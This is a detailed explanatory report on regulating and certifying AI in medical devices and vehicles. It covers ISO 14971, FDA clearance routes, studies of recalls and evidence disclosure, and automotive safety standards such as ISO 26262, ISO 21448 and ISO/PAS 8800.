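ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and compare the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer must reduce it and then judge the remaining risk. In the emergency department from the earlier example, the program misses about five of the 100 bleeds in every 1,000 scans. If one in ten of those patients suffers serious harm because of a longer wait, the estimated rate is one case of serious harm per 2,000 scans.

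The manufacturer must also consider how the program changes the radiologist's work. Nearly half of its alarms in that department are false. A patient whose bleed the program misses may wait longer than before, because flagged scans without bleeding go first. One remedy is a time limit, after which an unflagged scan moves to the top of the list. Ordinary code can enforce this limit, and a reviewer can verify it by conventional methods.

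This procedure suits a trained model better than one might expect. Engineers can rarely estimate how likely ordinary software is to fail, so they must assume that it will when they assign its safety class under IEC 62304. A trained model has a measured error rate, which the manufacturer can use in the risk analysis. But ISO 14971 does not explain how to decide whether a rate measured at three hospitals applies to a fourth, or how to allow for errors that mostly affect one kind of patient. It also sets no level of acceptable risk. The manufacturer of the bleeding program decides whether one case in 2,000 scans is acceptable, and the reviewer decides whether the manufacturer's reasons are convincing.

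### Standards written for medical AI

The most relevant standard on the associations' list is BS/AAMI 34971, a 2023 guide that applies ISO 14971 to machine learning. Team-NB and IG-NB cite it for questions about criteria for excluding data, sources of bias, and the competence of the people who label scans. It helps a manufacturer find hazards that a conventional risk analysis might overlook, such as labels from doctors who systematically miss small bleeds. It adds no pass-fail thresholds to ISO 14971.

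For matters it does not cover, the associations turn to AI standards written for all industries. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers how to measure the performance of a model that sorts cases into categories. It can help two laboratories calculate a detection rate the same way, but it can't help them decide what rate is good enough for head scans. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality. Team-NB and IG-NB warn that such general standards are "only applicable to a limited extent" to medical devices. They also ask manufacturers to identify the gaps between ISO 14971 and ISO/IEC 23894, the corresponding guidance on AI risks, so each company has to reconcile the two itself.

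Committees of the International Electrotechnical Commission have been working on more specific standards: IEC 63450, on the technical verification and validation of AI-enabled medical devices, and IEC 63521, on evaluating the performance of devices with machine learning. Britain already has BS 30440, a 2023 framework for validating AI in healthcare, written for both developers and the hospitals that buy their products. These documents can make evidence more uniform, but a standard for all medical AI can hardly set a tolerable miss rate, because that rate is different for brain haemorrhage and mild acne. The figure for the bleeding program would have to come from people who know how doctors treat patients with brain haemorrhage.

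### The American routes

In the United States, the manufacturer would most likely use the 510(k) route and look for an earlier device with the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer has to show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and that the new device is as safe and effective as the earlier one. Triage software for brain scans had no such predecessor until 2018, when the FDA used the De Novo procedure to authorise ContaCT, a Viz.ai program that flags suspected blocked arteries. The decision created a new device type to which manufacturers could claim equivalence for later triage programs, including those for bleeding.

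The new type came with special controls, which are conditions that every later device of that type must meet. The manufacturer must describe the algorithm and its limits, fix the test protocol in advance, and test the software on its own. The test data must include enough cases from important patient groups and types of scanner to estimate performance for each. These rules are more specific than Europe's general requirements, but like those requirements, they set no minimum detection rate.

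The earlier device provides an informal benchmark. If it found 94% of bleeds, a new program that finds 80% will be hard to defend. But manufacturers usually test their programs on different sets of scans. A program that finds 92% of bleeds in a set with many small ones may be better than a program that finds 94% in a set with mostly large ones, and the reviewer cannot tell which is better without details of both sets.

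If the manufacturer wanted the program to declare scans free of bleeding so that no radiologist had to read them, it would need another route. This intended use differs from triage because a doctor might never see a bleed that the program missed. The manufacturer could use the De Novo procedure if the FDA decided that special controls could manage the risk. Otherwise it would need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical studies of the program itself and an inspection of the manufacturer. The route for a type of software can change as experience grows. The first program to mark suspicious areas on mammograms went through premarket approval in 1998, but the FDA moved such programs to the 510(k) route in 2020.

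The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, describes the evidence the agency wants. It applies to both 510(k) submissions and premarket approvals, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Its nonbinding recommendations cover much the same subjects as the European questionnaire, including the origin of the data, the independence of test data, performance in subgroups, and monitoring after sale. The draft also includes an example of a model card, a short standard description of a model and its performance, and shows how a manufacturer could include one in the public summary of a 510(k) submission. Hospitals could then compare products without asking each manufacturer for the file. The FDA completed a separate guidance on predetermined change control plans in August 2025.

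American reviewers examine a submission for each new device that needs clearance, so the bleeding program could not be sold on the basis of a file about blocked arteries. However, the FDA does not normally inspect a company before clearing a 510(k) device. A European notified body does audit the company, but for class IIb it may not review the program's own file until later. A European audit might therefore expose a careless labelling team, while American reviewers are more likely to notice an unconvincing test report before the program is sold.

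### Whether the reviewer runs the model or sees the data

In both systems, reviewers mostly read what the manufacturer has written about its tests. European device law allows a notified body to demand further tests. When it assesses technical documentation, it must also either carry out adequate physical or laboratory tests or ask the manufacturer to do so, which means it can meet this duty without running the model. Team-NB and IG-NB's questions do not include a request for the network or the test scans. The closest question is whether the manufacturer can reproduce its results, and an auditor could turn that into a practical test by asking to watch. The AI Act will explicitly give notified bodies access to data sets where necessary.

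FDA reviewers don't normally run the model either. They can ask for case-by-case results and recalculate the manufacturer's figures, which may reveal a weakness that isn't visible in the summary. For example, a program that finds 190 of 200 bleeds has a detection rate of 95%, but the case-by-case results might show that it found all 140 large bleeds and only 50 of the 60 small ones, a rate of 83%. Radiologists are also more likely to miss small bleeds, so the program's help would be most useful there.

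Someone has to run the submitted version of the network on the same scans to confirm that it produced the reported results. Matching results would not reveal whether scans of the same patients were also in the training data. A reviewer who has the patient identifiers for both sets can find any overlap in seconds with a short program. If the developers supply only a written procedure for keeping the sets apart, the reviewer has to trust that they followed it.

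Team-NB expects that notified bodies will often need to see training and test data under the AI Act, but warns that the necessary security measures and data protection agreements might be too demanding for both sides. A secure computer at the manufacturer's premises would avoid some of this difficulty by letting the reviewer examine the scans without copying them, but it would not solve the shortage of independent test data. Collecting a few hundred scans with confirmed bleeds from hospitals not involved in development could take months, while running a frozen network on them would probably take less than a day.

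## What the record of authorised AI medical devices shows

Certifiers and regulators point to the many products with trained models that they have already approved. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries on the US FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Of these, 1,553 (96%) came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 1,230 entries (76%), followed by cardiovascular medicine with 154 and neurology with 76. Mesko found none that used a large language model. The FDA cautions that the list is not exhaustive, and a product can appear more than once if it has several clearances.

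Most of the FDA's experience with authorising AI devices is recent. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes an analysis of 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025. The FDA authorised fewer than two a year before 2015, but an average of 264 a year from 2023 to 2025. The devices came from 740 companies, 502 of which had only one device on the list, so reviewers of those devices had no earlier authorised AI product from the same company to refer to.

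The total shows that reviewers can process many applications, but not how well they judge them. About a third of the AI devices cleared under 510(k) descend from products without AI, and the rules allow a manufacturer to use a voluntarily recalled device as the predecessor. The list also omits applications that the FDA turned down, so nobody can use it to compare authorised products with rejected ones.

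### What the public summaries disclose

The FDA publishes a short summary of the supporting evidence for most devices it authorises. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the summaries of 691 devices authorised between September 1995 and July 2023. The table shows how many summaries contained each kind of information.

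| Information in the public summary | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 368 | 53% |
| Sample size | 323 | 47% |
| Whether the data were retrospective or prospective | 305 | 44% |
| Detection rate (sensitivity) | 166 | 24% |
| Number of study sites | 127 | 18% |
| Separate results for patient groups | 60 | 9% |
| Demographics of the study population | 31 | 4% |
| Effects on patients' health | 3 | under 1% |

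The studies that did appear were mostly small, with a median of 300 patients and a median of four sites, or about 75 patients per site. If half the patients at one site have the disease and the program finds 35 of those 37 cases, its true detection rate there could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, so the study can't show whether the program works equally well at all four sites.

In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined the public files of 903 devices listed by the end of August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 devices, or 56%. Of those studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without random assignment, and 12 were randomised. The files did not give the design of the other 259. Only 145 of the 505 studies reported data separately for men and women, and 117 did so for age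 groups.

Windecker and colleagues found 53 devices with prospective testing, 6% of their sample. Lin and colleagues also found 53, which was 8% of their smaller sample. The larger sample covers another year of authorisations and should include most of the same devices, so the two groups probably classified some vague summaries differently. Both percentages are best read as approximate.

A third count is much lower. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covered devices authorised up to 5 December 2025. They linked only 34 of them to trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry. Twelve had posted results, and three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. But they took the trial links from the FDA's summary pages, so they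 would have missed any registered trial that the summaries did not mention. They also matched peer-reviewed papers to only 12 devices, while Lin and colleagues, who searched by product and company name, found papers for 272 of their 691. The true number tested on patient outcomes is therefore probably higher than three, although a more thorough search is unlikely to find hundreds.

### Missing from the summary or missing from the file

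An FDA reviewer may have seen a sample size that the public summary omits. Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that the FDA releases summaries but omits most of the information in the applications. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the agency says its reviewers consider whether a study's participants were suitably diverse for the device's intended use. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a lack of published evidence does not necessarily mean poor oversight. The summaries are better evidence of what a hospital can find out before buying a device than of what the FDA knew when it cleared the device.

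Windecker and colleagues found that the public files for 218 devices, 24% of the total, explicitly stated that the company had not conducted a clinical performance study, so this finding does not depend on missing information. Some of these devices hardly need such a study, such as software that only builds a radiologist's work list or links scans in an archive. The lack of a study would be much more worrying for a program that detects disease. Critics would have a stronger case if they could show how many of the 218 devices make or suggest a diagnosis.

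Disclosure has improved in some respects. Lin and colleagues found separate results for patient groups in 19% of summaries from 2021 onwards, compared with under 3% before. But over the same period, the share reporting safety assessment results fell from 37% to 13%. Companies may have done fewer assessments or just written less about them, and the summaries don't show which.

### What manufacturers recalled, and why

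In the United States, a recall can mean either correcting a product or taking it off the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for 182 recalls in total. Of these recalls, 79 (43%) began within a year of clearance, about double the rate the paper cites for 510(k) devices in general. This suggests that some faults were already present when the FDA cleared the devices.

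The manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. The details often suggest causes other than a trained model's mistakes. Lin and colleagues give an example for each of the 40 recalled devices in their sample. One product gave false positives because of badly formulated laboratory probes, and another gave false negatives because of weak reagent packs. Other recalls concerned low battery life, a scanner loud enough to damage hearing, and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. The recall most likely to involve a faulty model was for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment. A single device, whose faults included errors in radiation dose, accounted for 27 of the 113 recalls in the sample, so a few products can make up much of a recall count.

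The FDA's categories for the causes of recalls do not separate the model from the rest of the software. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorts 162 recalls among 878 AI devices by recorded root cause. Software design accounted for 68 of them (42%), compared with 7% for other 510(k) devices. But the figure was 32% for software-related devices in general, so much of the difference arises because AI devices contain a lot of software. Another 37 AI recalls (23%) were still under investigation. None of the recorded categories refers to training data or to performance in a new population. If a network failed on scans from an unfamiliar machine, the record might list the cause as "software design", the same category used for a button that opens the wrong patient's file.

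### Do untested devices fail more often?

Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. If the link is causal, better evidence before sale would have prevented some of the failures, which supports the critics.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices. A simple comparison gives a similar result, with manufacturers recalling 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one.

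Hardware explains part of this gap. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of the software-only products. A CT scanner that uses a network to sharpen its images also has motors, cables and a patient table, and any of these can cause a recall. Its manufacturer may be able to show equivalence without a clinical study. Scanners would then have more recalls and fewer studies, even if the lack of studies caused none of the recalls.

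Ren and colleagues accounted for hardware and some thirty other factors. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimate the risk of a recall in the first year at 4.9% without a clinical study (uncertainty range 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). These ranges overlap almost completely. For devices whose files did not record whether there had been a study, the estimated recall rate was 1.39 times as high as for devices with a study, but the range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes 1, which would mean no difference. Ren and colleagues conclude that missing information is associated with a higher risk, using a standard that required only an 80% probability of an increase. Their data are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it.

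Lee and colleagues found that listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may press such companies to launch products too quickly. But they did not adjust for hardware, and a simpler explanation is that many large listed companies make scanners and other complex equipment. Large companies may also have more recalls because they have better systems for finding faults.

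### Why so few reports of harm

Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports in the FDA's database, covering 36 of the 691 devices they studied. Of these reports, 458 were for malfunctions, 30 for injuries and one for a death. These low numbers offer little reassurance, because hospitals cannot easily recognise and report the harm that a trained model causes.

The program that looks for brain bleeds misses five in every 100 even when it works as approved, so a single miss is not a sign that anything has broken. If its detection rate fell to 85% at a hospital with a different scanner, it would miss ten more in every 100. These misses would be spread over weeks and among several radiologists, who would find most of the bleeds when they read the scans, so each case would look to the staff like an ordinary delay. The hospital would notice the decline only if someone regularly compared the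 program's alerts with the final diagnoses. By contrast, a cracked probe or a program that will not start is obvious, which may be one reason why malfunctions dominate the reports.

The FDA does not treat the lack of reports as proof of safety. In April 2026 it refused a request to exempt certain radiology AI devices from premarket review. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. The agency also rejected the idea that earlier clearances of similar devices made new reviews unnecessary. The refusal supports the case for outside review, but the limits of monitoring also restrict the FDA's ability to find out which of its own clearances were mistakes.

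### Europe's less visible record

The clinical evidence that European law requires goes into a file that the public cannot see, so researchers search for published papers instead. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for papers on 173 CE-marked radiology products from 90 companies that were on sale in March 2023. They found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of the products. An earlier review had found papers for only 36 of 100 products in 2020. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with a paper rose from 39% to 81%, so new products alone do not explain the improvement.

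Most of the papers measured accuracy or technical feasibility. For 31% of the products, at least one paper went beyond these measures and assessed, for example, whether radiologists made better diagnoses with the software, whether patients' treatment changed, or what the product cost. Of the 421 papers added since the 2020 review, 45% were independent of the manufacturer and 16% were prospective.

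A product with no published paper may still have a thorough test report in its file, and a good paper may have appeared too late for the assessor to use. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (2024) found peer-reviewed external validation for only 42% of 26 approved products that analyse tissue slides. For about half of the 15 products with publications, the papers appeared after approval. The rise from 39% to 81% in radiology likewise shows that evidence accumulated while the products were already on sale, but it is little guide to what notified bodies required beforehand.

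Safety information in Europe is also scattered. Manufacturers issue field safety notices when they correct a device, and national authorities publish these on their own websites. Ren and colleagues started with 903 devices from the FDA's public list of AI devices. They used software to collect notices from the authorities' sites in 18 countries, and found 179 separate notices about 39 of the devices. Windecker and colleagues point out that Europe has no such public list.

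Eudamed, the EU's central database of medical devices, is beginning to change this. The database was not yet fully open to the public when Windecker and colleagues published their study in April 2025. Since 28 May 2026, manufacturers have had to register new devices in it, and notified bodies have had to enter the certificates they issue. The law also requires notified bodies to record certificates they refuse or withdraw, which could eventually show how often they turn manufacturers away. For class III and implantable devices, the public will be able to read a summary of safety and clinical performance that a notified body has checked. The bleeding program would need such a summary if it were in class III, but not if it were in class IIb. Eudamed does not give the public access to the technical documentation, and its section for reporting serious incidents was not among those that became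 compulsory in May.

### When outsiders tested the products

Independent studies of products in use provide more direct evidence about the quality of approval decisions, but some of the best-known failures involve products that device reviewers never approved. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a model by the American software company Epic that missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. They also cite IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose treatment advice often differed from that of doctors in Denmark and China. Epic and IBM sold these products without FDA clearance, although Abulibdeh and colleagues describe Watson as cleared. Both cases show that a model can perform worse than expected in a new hospital, but they don't show that reviewers overlooked a problem.

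Early software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms, which the FDA first approved in 1998, is a fairer test. Research at the time suggested it would help radiologists find more cancers without raising many more false alarms. In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of 43 American mammography centres in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. At the seven centres that adopted such software, the share of women without cancer who received a false alarm rose from 9.8% to 12.8%, and the biopsy rate increased by about a fifth. The detection rate rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could have been due to chance. The software was much cruder than a modern network, but its reviewers faced a difficulty that still exists. They had evidence about the program and some evidence about how radiologists would respond to its marks, but the evidence about radiologists did not match what happened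 in routine practice.

A newer mammography product did much better. Antonissen and colleagues mention MASAI, a Swedish trial of Transpara, a CE-marked program that scores mammograms for cancer risk. Its researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, the program's score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the radiologists could see the areas it had marked. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without the program. Screening with the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. False alarm rates were similar, at 1.5% with the program and 1.4% without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the program.

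Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which are often tumours that screening missed or that grew quickly. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the group with the program and 1.76 in the other group. The trial was designed to show that the program did no worse, and it showed this, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

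Transpara was already on sale when the trial began in 2021, so the notified body that first certified it did so without these results. Antonissen and colleagues add that prospective evidence this strong is still mostly limited to breast imaging, where screening programmes can enrol tens of thousands of people under a common procedure.

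## What automotive safety standards ask of a neural network

Carmakers rarely have evidence like the Swedish mammography trial before they sell a braking system, and rely mostly on engineering standards. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply to the pedestrian detector described earlier. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns the danger from malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns systems that work as built but perform inadequately. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to AI. None is law, though vehicle approval authorities may accept them as evidence.

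### ISO 26262: hazards and integrity levels

Engineers start with a hazard analysis of the vehicle function, whether or not it will use a neural network. The two main hazards of emergency braking are that the car brakes hard for no reason and that it fails to brake for a person. Engineers rate how badly each hazard could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the people involved could avoid that harm. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). Level D requires the worst rating on all three scales, and each step down on any scale lowers the level by one. Below level A, ordinary quality management is enough.

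A car that brakes hard for no reason on a busy motorway can cause a fatal crash behind it, and cars spend a lot of time on such roads. The hazard is at level C if engineers estimate that between 90% and 99% of the drivers behind would avoid the crash, and at level D if they estimate less than 90%. A failure to brake often gets a lower level because the driver is still supposed to brake. A driverless car has nobody else to brake, so the same detector would have to meet stricter requirements there.

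Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that drivers who trust an assistance system may become less attentive and less skilled. A safety estimate that assumes attentive drivers would then be too favourable, even though nothing in the car has malfunctioned. The paper recommends defining hazard more broadly to include such effects.

The software inherits the level of the hazard it is meant to prevent, and that level determines how strongly the standard recommends each engineering method. For example, the edition that Salay and colleagues studied makes no recommendation on independent parallel redundancy at levels A and B, recommends it at C, and highly recommends it at D.

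### Methods that work on the code but not on the weights

Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists the methods for software. Salay and colleagues counted 75 methods and sorted them by whether they apply to a learned component directly, after adaptation, or not at all. The table uses several of their examples and adds requirements tracing and structural coverage.

| Method | Program that runs the network | Trained weights |
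|---|---|---|
| Tracing requirements to the implementation | Applies | No weight corresponds to a requirement |
| Structural coverage | Applies | One image can execute nearly all the code |
| Rule against using a variable name twice | Applies | Has no meaning |
| Walk-through by a reviewer | Applies | Needs adapting, because nobody can follow the logic |
| Unit tests with boundary values or likely errors | Applies | Applies, but each test covers one input |
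| Fault injection | Applies | Applies, for example by changing weights at random |

A later report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), estimates how many of the standard's verification and testing methods remain usable, giving each highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one. If a component has no complete specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable. If it has a specification but nobody can interpret the implementation, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods do. A pedestrian detector has both problems, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable for it.

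Salay and colleagues suggest using a partial specification, such as a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. Engineers could use this rule to filter out some false detections, but it would not help them find pedestrians the network misses.

Engineers can still trace requirements to the training data, as *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes. This link proves only that the developers collected the training images. A reviewer whose comments appear with the paper objected that it gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements.

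These difficulties are worse when one network does everything from reading the camera to turning the wheel. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can divide software into units and examine each one. Such a network has no stable units, because retraining it on slightly different data can rearrange its structure. Salay and colleagues therefore advised against encouraging these designs. The detector in the braking example is easier to assess because it only passes rectangles to conventional code.

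The numerical failure targets in ISO 26262 concern random hardware faults. At level D, dangerous hardware failures must occur less than once in 100 million hours. A failure caused by radiation flipping a bit in the memory that holds the network's weights counts towards this target, and engineers can reduce the risk with error-correcting memory. Pedestrians that the network misses while the chip is working correctly do not count, even if it misses one in 50. For software, the standard sets no maximum error rate and relies on what Salay and Czarnecki describe as rigorous development.

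An engineer can therefore meet ISO 26262 for the camera's electronics, the processor and the program that runs the network, and still know little about how well the network detects people. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which studies a model that estimates battery charge, recommends deciding early which parts stay under ISO 26262 and which parts, such as the trained model, need ISO/PAS 8800.

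### ISO 21448: when nothing has broken

A detector that misses a pedestrian in low sun has usually not malfunctioned. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases and uses the term "triggering conditions" for the circumstances that set off the dangerous behaviour. Low sun can be one, as can a large umbrella that hides a person's head and shoulders.

The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers can work directly on known hazardous situations. If they discover that the network misses people under umbrellas, they can add umbrella images to the training data, install a radar or restrict where the function operates, and then test again. Unknown hazardous situations are harder because nobody can write a test for a situation nobody has thought of. Engineers look for them by driving long distances, running randomised simulations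 and studying accident reports. Once they find one, they can reduce its risk in the same way as any other known situation.

Engineers can never prove that they have found every hazard, so the manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It first sets an acceptance criterion, such as causing no more crashes than a comparable system already on the road, and then converts it into a testing target. For example, a manufacturer might accept one rear-end crash caused by unnecessary braking in 10 million hours, and estimate that one in 100 unnecessary brakings leads to a crash. The system may then brake unnecessarily once in 100,000 hours, and by the rule of three the engineers need 300,000 hours of driving without such an event. If one in 20 leads to a crash, they need 1.5 million hours. The amount of testing required therefore depends on both the manufacturer's criterion and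 the estimate of how often unnecessary braking causes a crash.

ISO 21448 also gives developers less guidance on building a network than ISO 26262 gives them on writing code. Salay and Czarnecki noted in 2018, while the standard was still being drafted, that it dealt with performance limits at the level of the vehicle and its safety concept, and had no software requirements like those in Part 6 of ISO 26262. Some of its methods do suit networks. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) matched six methods from the standard's 2019 predecessor with academic research. For example, it paired the analysis of triggering events with work on robustness. The 2022 edition has a short annex on machine learning, which *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists among the industry's main texts on the subject.

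### ISO/PAS 8800: a life cycle for the trained model

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to their inadequate performance. It does not cover hazard analysis, so the detector's developers receive their safety requirements from engineers who have already analysed the whole vehicle.

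*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) summarises the life cycle that follows. Developers start an assurance argument, which is a structured case for the system's safety, and write AI safety requirements. They then collect and manage data, develop the model, verify it against its requirements, validate it in the vehicle system and monitor it in use. The process is iterative. For example, if drivers' reports show that the detector misses people on electric scooters, the developers go back and write a new requirement.

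The document treats the data sets almost as engineering products. Developers must analyse how gaps or errors in the data could cause the system to violate a safety requirement, and must link each data requirement to the safety requirement it serves. ISO 26262 has no equivalent step. For the pedestrian detector, the analysis should identify any missing group, such as wheelchair users, before training begins.

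Testing must provide evidence that the model meets its requirements and some confidence that it has no unintended functions. Developers still use several methods from Part 6 of ISO 26262, such as tests at boundary values. Each test case must have a criterion for passing.

### A worked example with stop signs

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives an example of what these documents might contain. Hawkins, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, wrote the example for the British standards body BSI and sits on its committee for the subject. The example covers only part of ISO/PAS 8800, and its network detects traffic signs rather than pedestrians.

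| Work product | What the example contains |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements for the network | Find stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, limit false detections, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Requirements for the trained model | A mean average precision of at least 0.90, maintained over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to signs |
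| Data requirements | Images like those from the car's camera, British signs only, complete outlines, equal numbers of each sign, and every feasible combination of conditions |
| Development log | The type of network, the training choices and the reasons for selecting the final model |
| Verification report | Results on images prepared by people who did not develop the model |

The 95% requirement comes from an analysis of how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles, how many frames the system needs to confirm a sign, and the car's braking distance. Hawkins does not state the permitted number of missed signs or show the calculation. The false-detection requirement most plausibly means that the network may report a stop sign that isn't there in up to 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, that would be about one false report every three seconds, so the rest of the system must wait for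 several frames to agree before it brakes. An advertising board that looks like a stop sign could still make the network report a sign in many frames in a row.

Mean average precision combines precision, the share of the network's detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real signs that it finds. A detection counts as correct only if its rectangle overlaps the true one by enough. A network that finds 92% of stop signs and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of 0.92. It would pass the threshold of 0.90 but fail the requirement to find signs in 95% of frames. Hawkins warns that the developers must justify their threshold against all three safety requirements, and an assessor would have good reason to examine that justification closely.

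The data requirements are also demanding. The listed levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage give 1,728 combinations, although some are not feasible. The data set has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, an average of 30 images per combination, or less than one of each kind of sign. The developers found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones. They used simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, then checked random samples. The evidence for rare conditions therefore depends on how realistic the artificial weather is. The photographs came from Germany, so the developers removed signs that British roads don't have.

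The example handles model selection well. The developers train many candidates, choose among them with one test set, and keep a separate set for the final verification. This prevents a company from submitting the luckiest of 20 equally good networks. The verification set includes extra images of difficult cases, such as an obstructed sign in fog and poor light.

In the final test, the chosen model keeps an average precision of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. The developers are supposed to show that the network spots signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver, but Hawkins gives no figure for drivers and does not convert the haze scale into metres of visibility. If the result were inadequate, the developers could agree with the vehicle engineers that the car should operate only up to a certain level of fog.

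A pedestrian detector would need the same work products, but its developers would have a harder task. British regulations define every traffic sign, so an assessor can check whether any are missing from the data, but no official catalogue lists every posture, garment and mobility aid. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for a pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, though it is a demonstration system that runs in a simulator.

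### No common pass mark, and a revision under way

Hawkins chose the threshold of 0.90 for the example. ISO/PAS 8800 discusses metrics and how to design thresholds, but it sets no error rate that every detector must meet. Manufacturers choose their own figure and justify it, as they do with the notified bodies' questionnaire for medical AI.

A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a type of document that ISO can publish with less agreement than a full international standard needs. A simple majority of the committee members who vote is enough. ISO held the ballot between August and October 2024. A company can claim conformity with a PAS as it can with a full standard, but ISO must convert or withdraw the document within six years.

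The revision has barely begun. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, and in March the committee abandoned a plan for a new two-part PAS. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for a full standard instead, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements. Part 2 will apply to every kind of AI technology and application, so it is unlikely to set a numerical limit for pedestrian detectors. Later parts could be more specific about machine learning.

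Two technical reports in preparation since June 2026 will give advice but set no requirements. The German standards institute DIN lists them as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026). The report on metrics could at least help assessors compare results from different manufacturers. Committees are also revising the older standards, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* (2024) and DIN's *Road vehicles* (2025).

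### Safety cases for automated driving

If the same detector went into a self-driving car, two more documents would matter. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires the developer of an autonomous product to write a safety case and have an independent assessor examine it. It lists many hazards and failures that the developer must either consider or justify leaving out. For example, a developer might have to explain how the detector handles people in costumes. UL 4600 does not set a pass mark for performance either.

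ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to those systems, and so connects evidence about one network with evidence about the whole driving system. In the whole system, a lidar sensor may detect a pedestrian that the camera network misses.

### What the certificates cover

Certification companies already sell certificates for several of these documents, and most of the announced ones cover how a company works. In April 2025, the German certifier DEKRA issued its first ISO/PAS 8800 certificate to the Shanghai safety firm MUNIK for a development process, according to *MUNIK Receives DEKRA's First ISO/PAS 8800 Certificate for Automotive AI Safety* (2025), a press release carried in The Bradford Era. SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024*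 (2025) describes a certificate for the Chinese carmaker Geely, and says SGS-TÜV Saar confirmed after several audits that Geely's "newly established safety process architecture" complied with the document. TÜV Rheinland (2026) issued its first certificate in August 2026, for the management processes of a research centre at the carmaker Dongfeng.

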